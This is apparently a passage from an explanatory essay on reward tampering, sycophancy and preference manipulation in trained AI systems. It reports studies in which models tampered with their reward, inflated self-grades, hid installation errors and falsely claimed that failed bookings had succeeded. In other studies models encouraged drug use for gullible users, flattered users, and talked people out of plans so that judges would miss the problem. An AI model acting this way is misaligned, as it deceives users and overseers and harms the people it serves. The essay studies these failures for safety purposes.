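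Suppose the grid holds only one rock and one diamond. The last column below gives each result's score under the function the designers intended, which adds a point for the diamond and subtracts one for the rock.

| What the agent does | Diamond setting | Rock setting | Best reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user and the settings | −1 | +1 | 1, for the rock alone | −1 |
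| Visits the user | +1 | −1 | 1, for the diamond alone | 1 |
| Flips the diamond setting and avoids the user | +1 | +1 | 2, for both | 0 |

A standard agent maximises the total reward it will receive, under whatever settings apply at the time. It therefore flips the diamond setting to +1, avoids the user, who would turn the rock setting back to −1, and pushes everything into the goal area. Once both objects are there, it collects 100 points every 50 steps, while an honest agent collects 50, so it soon makes up for a detour of a few steps. By the designers' measure it has achieved nothing, because the rock cancels out the diamond.

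The usual mathematical description of the grid does not mark this as cheating. Everitt and colleagues point out that stepping on a setting counts as tampering only because people regard those two squares as the reward function and expect the agent to leave them alone. To find incentives to tamper, they draw a causal influence diagram, a graph of what affects what in a decision problem. In the grid's diagram, a path runs from the agent's action through the settings to its later rewards. This path does not guarantee that the agent would gain by tampering, but without it there would be nothing to gain. An agent that judged its whole plan by its present settings, for instance, would have no reason to raise them.

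A second gridworld illustrates tampering with inputs. The agent sees only four squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special square. The fake diamond then moves with the agent, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. Doing this makes it harder for an agent to find its way around if it needs the same view to navigate. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can fool that camera and keep its own view clear, so the incentive to tamper is stronger.

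### Do trained systems pursue reward?

The delusion box and the gridworlds rest on the assumption that an agent chooses whatever brings it the most reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes that this describes systems trained by reinforcement learning in practice. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward, and argues that training is unlikely to produce such an agent.

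In Turner's main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the action, such as recognising a piece of trash and reaching for it, so the robot becomes more likely to act the same way in similar situations. The robot may later learn that the button is what changes its behaviour. But no press has strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button, so the robot has no particular reason to seize it. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button itself would train it to press buttons and leave the trash on the floor. Turner thinks this is roughly why most people don't wirehead.

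The usual reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it must produce agents that pursue reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours pursuing reward, the goal and red objects. He also points to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things.

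Some algorithms come with proofs that they converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner argues that the conditions of these proofs don't hold in the real world. If those conditions held for people, everyone would eventually seek out the pleasure of cocaine, even if it were on the other side of the world and they had never tried it.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about an idealised agent that must learn its goal from its observations. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen asks listeners to imagine a magic box that displays a number between zero and one for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The box is a perfect measure of what the designers want, so the trouble can't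 come from a badly chosen target.

The agent's experience fits two explanations equally well. Its reward may depend on the number on the box, or on the number that reaches the camera. These numbers differ only if something gets between the box and the camera, such as a slip of paper with a 1 on it. If the agent puts the slip there, its reward rises to 1. It might suspect that its designers cared about the box, but everything it knows about its goal comes through the reward, which has just risen. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent may decide that sending the reward was what satisfied people all along, and that no observation can refute this. The agent then has a reason to take control of the channel that delivers the reward.

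The two arguments assume different agents. Cohen's agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person could, and plans ahead to maximise whatever it has identified. Turner's argument covers policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without building a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but doesn't think real training produces anything like AIXI. So the disagreement is mostly about which kind of agent developers will build. The writer Gwern disputes Turner's view and holds that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by the essay. A system that plans by searching for actions with high predicted reward fits Cohen's assumptions much better than the trash robot does.

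Turner points out two weak spots in his argument. If an agent trains on many different tasks, pursuing reward would help with all of them, while each specific skill would help with only a few. He also says he has not analysed what happens when developers start from a language model already trained on large amounts of text. This gap has become more important since 2022 because developers now usually build assistants this way. A language model has already learned about rewards, scores and ways to cheat them before its reinforcement learning begins. The trash robot learns about its button only after its habits have formed, but a language model may use its knowledge of rewards from the start, and training can strengthen that reasoning.

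### Language models with a hand on the reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of the company's model Claude on a series of tasks it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it the chance to alter its own reward function. It did so in far fewer than one per cent of roughly 33,000 trials. Tampering could therefore emerge in a language model, but it stayed very rare even after training that pushed the model towards it. This fits Turner's view better than the view that trained systems naturally pursue their reward.

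A language model can control its reward much more easily if developers let it grade itself. Many training methods already rely on self-assessment. Constitutional AI, for example, uses a model's criticism of its own answers to produce training data. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when a model's grade for its own work becomes its reward.

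They begin with a short proof. Suppose an agent can always obtain the maximum reward of 1 by manipulating the measurement, while honest work earns at most some amount r that is less than 1. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ for each step. If it manipulates at every step, its total is:

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

If it does one step of honest work and then behaves as profitably as possible, its total is at most:

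r + γ / (1 − γ)

The first total is larger by at least 1 − r, whatever the discount. With r = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, constant manipulation earns a total of 10, and a single honest step lowers the total to at most 9.8. A model that sets its own reward meets the proof's condition exactly, because it can always give itself a reward of 1.

Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. The researchers scored the summaries using a standard measure of overlap with a reference text. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

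The researchers compared three conditions. In the control condition, the model answered and received the external score as its reward. In the "honest" condition, it also graded its own answer between 0 and 1, but the grade had no effect on its reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The last two used the same prompts, so any difference between them came from whether the grade determined the reward.

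On the summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while the external score of its work stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, the same model reached about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation by subtracting the average external score from the average grade. For summaries, grade inflation was about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest condition. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition. In the honest condition, it was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic.

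The difference of 0.37 on the summaries therefore comes from making the grade the reward. Africa and Ting attribute the other 0.55 to ordinary overconfidence. Some of that 0.55 may instead come from the measure, since a good one-sentence summary can share few words with the reference text and still deserve a high grade. This doesn't affect the comparison between conditions, because they used the same measure.

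Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic too, but still got about 75 per cent of the sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that more capable models may treat honest work and manipulation as two sources of reward that add up. But a correct sum earned no extra reward in this condition unless it also led to a higher grade. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do most of the sums, and nothing in the training penalised it for getting them right.

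The results are less of a problem for Turner's argument than they may seem. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, one of the policy-gradient algorithms his essay covers, and the models wrote a grade in every round. Some grades were higher than others by chance, and training made the higher ones more common. Turner describes this mechanism, which doesn't require the models to want reward or even to represent it. He advises keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can predict how pressing the button would change it, whereas Llama and Mistral could press it, by writing grades, from the first round.

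A system can wirehead without being a reward optimizer if an action it already takes feeds directly into its reward. Developers can prevent the simple version by disconnecting the grade from the reward, as in the honest condition. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for more capable models, which could learn that their grades also influence whether people trust and deploy them. Their experiment can't test this because it used small models and the simplest possible form of tampering.

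### When the reward is a person's contentment

The argument about wireheading people goes back to proposals such as Hibbard's happiness recogniser. Yudkowsky objected that a system trained to produce smiling human faces might behave well while it was weak, then fill the world with microscopic smiling faces once it was powerful enough. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of outcome perverse instantiation: a system satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. A machine whose goal is to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles in a smile. If its goal is to make them happy, it might implant electrodes in their pleasure centres, as Olds and Milner did with their rats.

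The electrodes are a harder case than the microscopic faces. A better recogniser would not classify the faces as people. But people with electrodes in their pleasure centres may really feel intense pleasure, so the machine would get the maximum score even if pleasure were measured perfectly. If this outcome is bad, the mistake is using pleasure as the score.

Milder forms of wireheading a person don't require surgery. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more likes. Similarly, *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* notes that recommender systems aiming for engagement can get more of it by influencing users' moods and preferences. Both sources describe an incentive but don't measure the size of the effect. The assistant that soothes Alice's worries about her health has the same incentive, since she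 gives more stars when she feels calm.

Turner's objection is less reassuring about people than about the reward signal. A recommender can change someone's mood without pursuing its reward. Training can teach it to send soothing messages in the same way that it teaches the robot to pick up trash, while the reward channel works as designed. The objection does give a reason to think the extreme cases are less likely, because a system that learns by trial and error won't discover brain surgery by chance. To use electrodes, a machine would have to plan, as Cohen's agent does, and have the means to carry out the plan.

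### The nanny with the dopamine drip

Others have objected that a machine capable of such a plan would recognise that the plan was a mistake. In a *New Yorker* article, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". Richard Loosemore attacked this kind of scenario in his 2014 paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. After long discussions with Loosemore, Sotala restated the argument in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*.

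Suppose programmers test an AI with increasingly difficult requests. They ask it to put a red block on a green one, to turn off the lights and to write a sonnet. Then they ask whether "a spring day" would work as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the AI replies that it wouldn't scan. To get this far, it must use a great deal of context to work out what people mean. An AI that took "make people happy" as an order for dopamine drips would have to ignore all of that context, and an AI that did so would have failed much earlier, for instance by writing a sonnet when asked to move a block.

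Sotala agrees that this makes many of the standard thought experiments misleading. He adds that programmers can't wire a sentence such as "maximise human happiness" directly into an AI. He still finds the thought experiments useful for people who assume that a simple rule would keep an AI safe, since they show that human values are hard to put into one sentence. But most concepts are too, so this doesn't prove that human values are unusually hard for a machine to learn.

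He then separates two claims that he thinks the debate had confused. The indifference thesis holds that an AI can harm people without any hostility, by not caring about something they value, as builders pave over ants' nests. Sotala expects most people to accept it. The difficulty thesis holds that it is really difficult to get an AI to care about human values in the right way. Sotala once held a strong version of this thesis, but here he claims only that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. One reason for the change is that learning algorithms had picked up complicated concepts as a by-product of quite simple tasks. Language models have since provided considerably more evidence of this.

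Sotala defends the weaker claim by describing how a system could pass Loosemore's tests and still have the wrong values. It might behave well during testing because it predicts that its programmers would otherwise change its values. That would explain why nobody noticed the problem, but not how the system came to have the wrong values. Sotala suggests this could happen because the same examples of good behaviour can be generalised in more than one way. He describes someone high on the psychopathy spectrum who believed, until a rather late age, that people cried as a deliberate strategy to get sympathy. The person was socially successful, even charismatic, and discovered the mistake only when a partner was crying in their arms. He also raises the possibility that many people behave decently mainly because others hold them to account, and would act differently if they had enough power.

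Sotala quotes a more optimistic view from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel expects that an AI taught human values consistently and thoroughly, in many real situations, will very probably hold those values once it reaches human-level intelligence. His prediction applies only if the AI has little computing power beyond what it needs to fulfil its teachers' requests.

Loosemore's objection works against the idea that a machine would wirehead people because it misunderstood them. But, like the objection to the chocolate bar example, it is limited because developers can still train a machine that understands people on something other than what they meant. In Loosemore's tests, the AI scores well by doing what the programmer meant, whereas a contentment score rewards this only when it makes people more content. Goertzel's expectation has the same problem, because training on a contentment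 score does not consistently teach human values. It trains the assistant to respect Alice's request for healthy food on days when that pleases her and to talk her out of it on other days.

In Africa and Ting's experiment, Llama likewise wrote worse summaries when its reward didn't depend on their quality. The model that Williams and colleagues trained is a closer parallel, because it had already learned to behave well but still picked up harmful ways of pleasing people.

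Both experiments used small models and narrow training. A large assistant also learns from many examples that reward it for doing what people meant, and if Turner is right, habits formed early may resist later pressure. How well this protects people depends on how much of the training rewards contentment and how often the assistant meets situations where contentment conflicts with the original request.

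## How training on approval rewards approval that is not earned

Developers usually train an assistant on approval rather than on contentment itself. People give approval by choosing between two answers or pressing a thumbs-up button. An assistant can earn it by giving a better answer, but can also get it by flattering people, hiding its failures, making false claims sound convincing, pressing for a good rating, or picking out the users who are easiest to please. Favourable feedback gained in these other ways is manufactured approval. RLHF can't separate it from earned approval, because a rating records that a person approved but not why.

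### From one comparison to a habit

The Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF uses to learn scores from people's choices between two answers, has a more compact form that uses the sigmoid function to turn a number into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If it is zero, each answer has an even chance. To fit the reward model, developers reduce a penalty for each comparison:

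penalty = −log sigmoid(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

With enough comparisons, the gap between two scores settles where the predicted win rate equals the real one.

As an illustration, suppose Alice asks whether her meal plan is healthy, and it isn't. An honest answer explains what is missing and has a quality of 1. A flattering answer calls the plan excellent and has a quality of 0.5. The rater enjoys praise, which adds a bias of 1 to the flattering answer, so it seems to be worth 1.5:

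P(flattering answer preferred) = sigmoid(1.5 − 1) = sigmoid(0.5) ≈ 0.62

Without the bias, the flattering answer would win only 38 per cent of comparisons. The reward model has no access to the true qualities, so it fits the 62 per cent by scoring the flattering answer half a point above the honest one, when it should be half a point below. More comparisons from raters with the same bias would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error. The flattering answer would win most comparisons as long as more than half of the raters had the bias.

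The last step of RLHF can turn a weak preference into a strong habit. Developers usually train the policy to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If λ is the weight of that penalty, the best policy chooses each answer with a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(r(answer) / λ)

If the starting model gives Alice the two answers equally often, training with λ at 1 produces a model that flatters her 62 per cent of the time, the same rate at which raters preferred flattery. With λ at 0.1, the half-point gap makes flattery e^5 (about 148) times as likely as honesty, so the model flatters her more than 99 per cent of the time.

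In this example, praise is harmful only if it replaces the truth. An honest answer that opened with a compliment would score 2, higher than both of the others. The conflict arises when the only way to please Alice is to tell her something false. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted.

Williams and colleagues cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) for the finding that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs, and for some evidence that RLHF contributes. They add that it is unclear how much of this tendency comes from RLHF and how much from the text the models first learned from.

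### Failures the rater cannot see

In 2017 Amodei and colleagues described a simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The people evaluating it misread its movements, as Lang, Foote and colleagues note in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). An assistant that browses the web or runs software has many more opportunities to mislead its evaluators, because they don't see most of its work.

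Lang and colleagues work out what RLHF learns in this situation. A rater who sees only a log of the work forms beliefs about what might have happened, and judges the log by the average value of those possibilities:

apparent value = Σ (belief that an event happened, given the log) × (true value of that event)

They assume that the same events always produce the same log and that raters compare logs by the Bradley–Terry rule. With unlimited data, RLHF then learns the apparent value and trains the policy to maximise it.

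Raters can err in both directions. Let O be the average amount by which they overrate a policy's results, and U the average amount by which they underrate them. For any policy,

average apparent value − average true value = O − U

If the policy that looks best to raters is not really the best, and the policy that is really best does not look best to them, then the first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the second. Its O − U must be larger, so, as Lang and colleagues prove, it must have a higher O, a lower U, or both. A higher O, which they call deceptive inflation, means the policy gains by making raters overrate its work. A lower U, which they call overjustification, means the policy gives up real value to show raters how well it did.

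In one of their examples, an assistant has to install a software package, and the installation may fail. The assistant can let the error message appear in the log or redirect it to where nobody will see it. A rater who finds nothing about the package in the log can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that never trying is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −1.5 because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. If the rater gives probability p to a hidden failure, they will value a log that doesn't mention the package at −1.5p on average. Hiding the error then gets a higher rating than showing it whenever p is below two-thirds, so even a rater who thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely will reward the assistant for hiding it.

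Making raters more suspicious creates another problem. In a second example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, and a rater who distrusts this rewards the assistant for printing long, detailed logs that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. In small simulations of both examples, the trained agents changed their behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicted.

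Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm an accurate model of what the rater believes. This led to the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF had missed it, although they attributed one of these successes to luck. Even an accurate model can't recover information that the ratings never contained. When an installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide any errors, so no comparison between logs could reveal that the user objects to the arrangement.

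### Wrong answers that persuade

A rater can also see the whole answer and still misjudge it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen and colleagues, examined this with factual questions and programming tasks. The models became better at convincing people that their wrong answers were right. Williams and colleagues summarise the main finding as RLHF leading models to mislead human evaluators into giving incorrect feedback.

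One explanation is that the reward came from an imperfect stand-in for correctness. To test this, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, which they gave only for a correct answer to a factual question or a program that passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the factual questions, this training did not improve the models' explanations, which were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to mark the answers "unsure".

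So people can approve of an answer less than it deserves, as well as more. A developer who switches from rewarding approval to rewarding correctness may end up with a better model that people like no more than the old one. The switch is also possible only where someone can check the answers. Developers can run tests on a program, but nobody has an equivalent way to check whether Alice should worry less about her health.

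### What simulated users taught a model

The crudest way to get a good rating is to ask for one. If Alice's assistant ended a reply with "Five stars would mean a lot to me" and this raised her ratings even slightly, training would reinforce the sentence, just as it reinforces compliments. Subtler pressure influences what the user does before rating the reply. Williams and colleagues saw a model learn to apply this kind of pressure, along with several other ways to get approval.

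The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from single replies marked good or bad, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without needing pairs of answers. They applied this method repeatedly to conversations in four settings, with about 128,000 opening prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played most of the users, but its ratings in the advice setting weren't realistic enough, so GPT-4o-mini supplied them.

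| Setting | What tended to earn a thumbs-up | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | Encourage drug use, violence or theft, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking help | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim success, ignore the error, or question whether the trip was a good idea |
| Advice about a first risky step, such as smoking | A good experience after taking the step | Leave out the drawbacks so that the user would go ahead |
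| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the advice setting, the model gets a higher rating if it persuades an undecided user to take the risky step, because she enjoys it and then rates the rest of the conversation more generously. Questioning the trip works similarly, since a user who no longer wants to fly to New York has less reason to mind that the booking failed.

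Williams and colleagues also found the harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. They expected stronger manipulation when they rewarded the model over conversations of up to ten steps, but harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with training on one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence of what better long-range training would do.

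### Finding the users who are easiest to please

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to use drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of simulated user. "Gameable" users had background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement. The others had descriptions suggesting independence, and they preferred sound advice.

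Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one demonstration, the trained model received two messages that differed only in the user's character traits, and it gave a harmful reply to one and a suitable reply to the other. The result held even when the descriptions no longer said that these users were gullible.

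A simple calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose that every gameable user approves only of harmful replies and every other user approves only of good ones:

- good replies for everyone win approval from 98 per cent of users
- harmful replies for everyone win approval from 2 per cent
- harmful replies for gameable users and good replies for the rest win approval from 100 per cent

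A model can gain the extra 2 per cent only if it can tell users apart. In standard RLHF, paid annotators usually rate answers to prompts that contain nothing about the annotators. Other annotators' ratings then outweigh a bias that only a few share, as in the example of Alice's meal plan. But when users rate their own conversations, the model can learn something about each rater from the conversation. Williams and colleagues point out that features such as memory, which let an assistant adapt to one person, could also let that person's feedback train it into harmful behaviour that nobody else sees.

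The researchers also gave one of these models a private scratchpad to reason in before replying, which it had not had during training. Its reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply by appealing to the user's well-being, and sometimes misread the user's situation to do so. It often included plans to deceive users, supposedly for their own good. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning but don't treat it as proof of intent, because a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

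### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up as much as 75 per cent of the total.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried giving the judge a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale of harmfulness. In a fourth version, they kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version did best in every setting.

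In the booking setting, filtering made the behaviour harder to catch. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had gone through, because the judge recognised this as a lie. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge often did not flag. The judge is in effect a second rater with its own blind spots, so training favours whatever pleases the user and the judge does not flag.

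Blind spots are only part of the explanation. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity gave little warning of the problem. Scores often barely changed after training, even when every simulated user was gameable. When only 2 per cent were gameable, the therapy model scored the same as the original model. Adding safety data improved the therapy models' scores without making them much less harmful to the users they targeted, so a developer relying on the benchmarks might conclude that the safeguard had worked. The benchmark prompts differ from the conversations in which the model learned to misbehave. An LLM judge that reads replies to the training prompts can catch the overt cases, but only the developer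 has access to those prompts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after Williams and colleagues published their results, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that many ChatGPT users found excessively flattering. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

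OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave more detail, reporting that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

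Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores the honest answer half a point higher, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer one point higher. The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the total weight, even if the main signal is as accurate as before.

The thumbs-up data may not have been the only cause of the episode. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed in combination. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. It has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

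The checks before launch failed to catch the model's sycophancy. OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The model also did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. A trial that measures whether people like a model can't show whether they like it for the wrong reasons. OpenAI has since made sycophancy tests part of its launch process.

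### How often assistants take the user's side

OpenAI's posts give no figures for how sycophantic the model was. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The study used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful actions.

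The paper's headline figure, repeated by the technology news site The Decoder, is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. It is clear from the underlying numbers that this refers to percentage points. In a preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, people endorsed the user in 39 per cent of their replies to the advice requests, and the 11 models averaged about 87 per cent. With that gap of 48 percentage points, the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did, rather than about one and a half times as often, as "49% more often" literally means.

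The overall figure of 49 appears to be the average of the three sets' results (48, 51 and 47). If so, it isn't a pure comparison with humans. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers selected posts that readers had condemned, and the set of harmful actions has no human replies.

These rates also cover only the replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action. Cheng and colleagues excluded the rest, which made up between 57 and 86 per cent of each model's replies to the advice requests and 68 per cent of the human ones, because their human annotators often disagreed about subtler forms of endorsement. When they counted clear endorsements as a share of all replies, most models still endorsed users more often than people did, but Qwen and Mistral-7B did not.

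### What flattery does to the person who receives it

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, participants chatted with a modified GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participants' actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

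The table shows how the flattered participants differed from the criticised ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

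Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote to the other person. Of those who had read criticism, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattery, possibly because the flattering replies were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Neither a more neutral tone nor a label saying the reply came from an AI significantly changed the effect on people's judgements.

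Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that no group received neutral advice, explaining that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Without such a group, the experiments can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery and how much from criticism. This matters most in the live chats, for which the researchers chose ambiguous conflicts. Some of those participants may have been in the right, and the critical model would still have pushed them towards apologising. The experiments also measured only what people said and intended after a single session, so they don't show a lasting change in what people want.

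The experiments give stronger evidence about what people reward. Participants rated the flattering replies between 9 and 15 per cent higher in quality and trusted the model more. They were also about 13 per cent more likely to say that they would use it again for similar questions. In the live chats, the flattering model's quality rating was nearly half a point higher on the seven-point scale. The example of Alice's meal plan assumes this kind of rater bias, and the experiments measured it in people discussing their own lives. Some participants described the flattering model as objective or fair, and they did so about as often as those who had talked to the critical one.

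Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models between March and August 2025, and the results show no general decline in endorsement from GPT-4o to its successor, GPT-5. They used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update that OpenAI withdrew. When replies to advice requests took a clear position, both models endorsed the user about 91 per cent of the time. Counting all replies, the figures in the preprint imply that clear endorsement of harmful actions fell from about 15 per cent with GPT-4o to 4 per cent with GPT-5, while clear endorsement in ordinary advice rose from about 19 to 39 per cent. These tests are now more than a year old and don't show whether models released since then flatter people less.

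## Changing people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy

An assistant can get a good rating by flattering a user, which leaves their standards unchanged, or by changing the standards themselves. If it talks Alice out of worrying about her health, she enjoys the burgers and truthfully says so, and her rating contains no error for a developer to correct.

### Preferences that move with the system's actions

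Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function. To allow for people who change, Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how she judges an outcome, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. In the resulting Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), every θ has its own reward function R_θ, and an action can alter the person as well as the world:

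P(next state, next θ | current state, current θ, action)

The same outcome can now have more than one value. Alice gives burgers a higher score once she has stopped caring about her health, so a designer has to decide which Alice does the scoring. A natural choice is to let her judge each moment as she is at that moment. If θ_t is her cognitive state at step t, the system then maximises

total = Σ_t R_θ_t(state, action, next state)

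Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, one of eight candidate objectives they compare. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning maximise something close to it, because they usually count clicks as they come in, and a click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the paper's main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy videos. Bob doesn't want them. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who does, although he returns to his old self if the system leaves him alone for a step. His original self scores the first exposure at −100. Each later exposure earns 100, because by then a conspiracy theorist is doing the scoring. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him the videos at every one of H steps earns

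total = −100 + 100 × (H − 1)

The optimisation horizon, H, is the number of steps ahead for which a system counts reward when it chooses an action. Converting Bob loses the system 100 points over one step, breaks even over two and gains 100 over three, so when H is three or more, its best policy is to convert him immediately and keep him converted. No policy is best by the standards of both Bob's original self, who would score the same three exposures at −300, and the conspiracy theorist, who would score them at 300.

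More generally, suppose that changing a person has a one-off cost c and then earns g more per step than leaving her alone would. Influence pays when

(H − 1) × g > c

The campaign against Alice's worries works the same way, except that the assistant's loss is spread over several weeks. A small gain is enough if the horizon is long. If c is 100 and g is 1, influence produces a net gain from the 102nd step, which a system that acts once a day reaches in a little over three months. Many systems have no fixed horizon and instead discount each further step by a factor γ. For them, influence produces a net gain when γ is greater than c / (c + g), which is 0.5 in Bob's case and about 0.99 in the example with the small gain.

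To judge whether a system has influenced someone's preferences, Carroll and colleagues compare how her preferences develop with how they would have developed had the system done nothing, which is the inaction baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive when every optimal policy for it makes her preferences develop differently from that baseline.

Their Theorem 1 gives a condition under which real-time reward must create such an incentive. It applies when a person has two possible cognitive states, and a particular action reliably and permanently moves her from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after changing her than it ever could without changing her, then every optimal policy changes her when the horizon is long enough. The condition doesn't include the reward lost in making the change, because a one-time loss becomes negligible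 when averaged over enough steps.

The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because his conversion wears off, but the calculation gives the same result since the videos that keep him converted also earn the reward. The theorem does cover some changes that most people would welcome, such as an assistant teaching Alice to love lentils, as long as lentils then please her more than anything did before. The theorem describes the best policy, which a real training process may never reach.

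### Why a short horizon is not a cure

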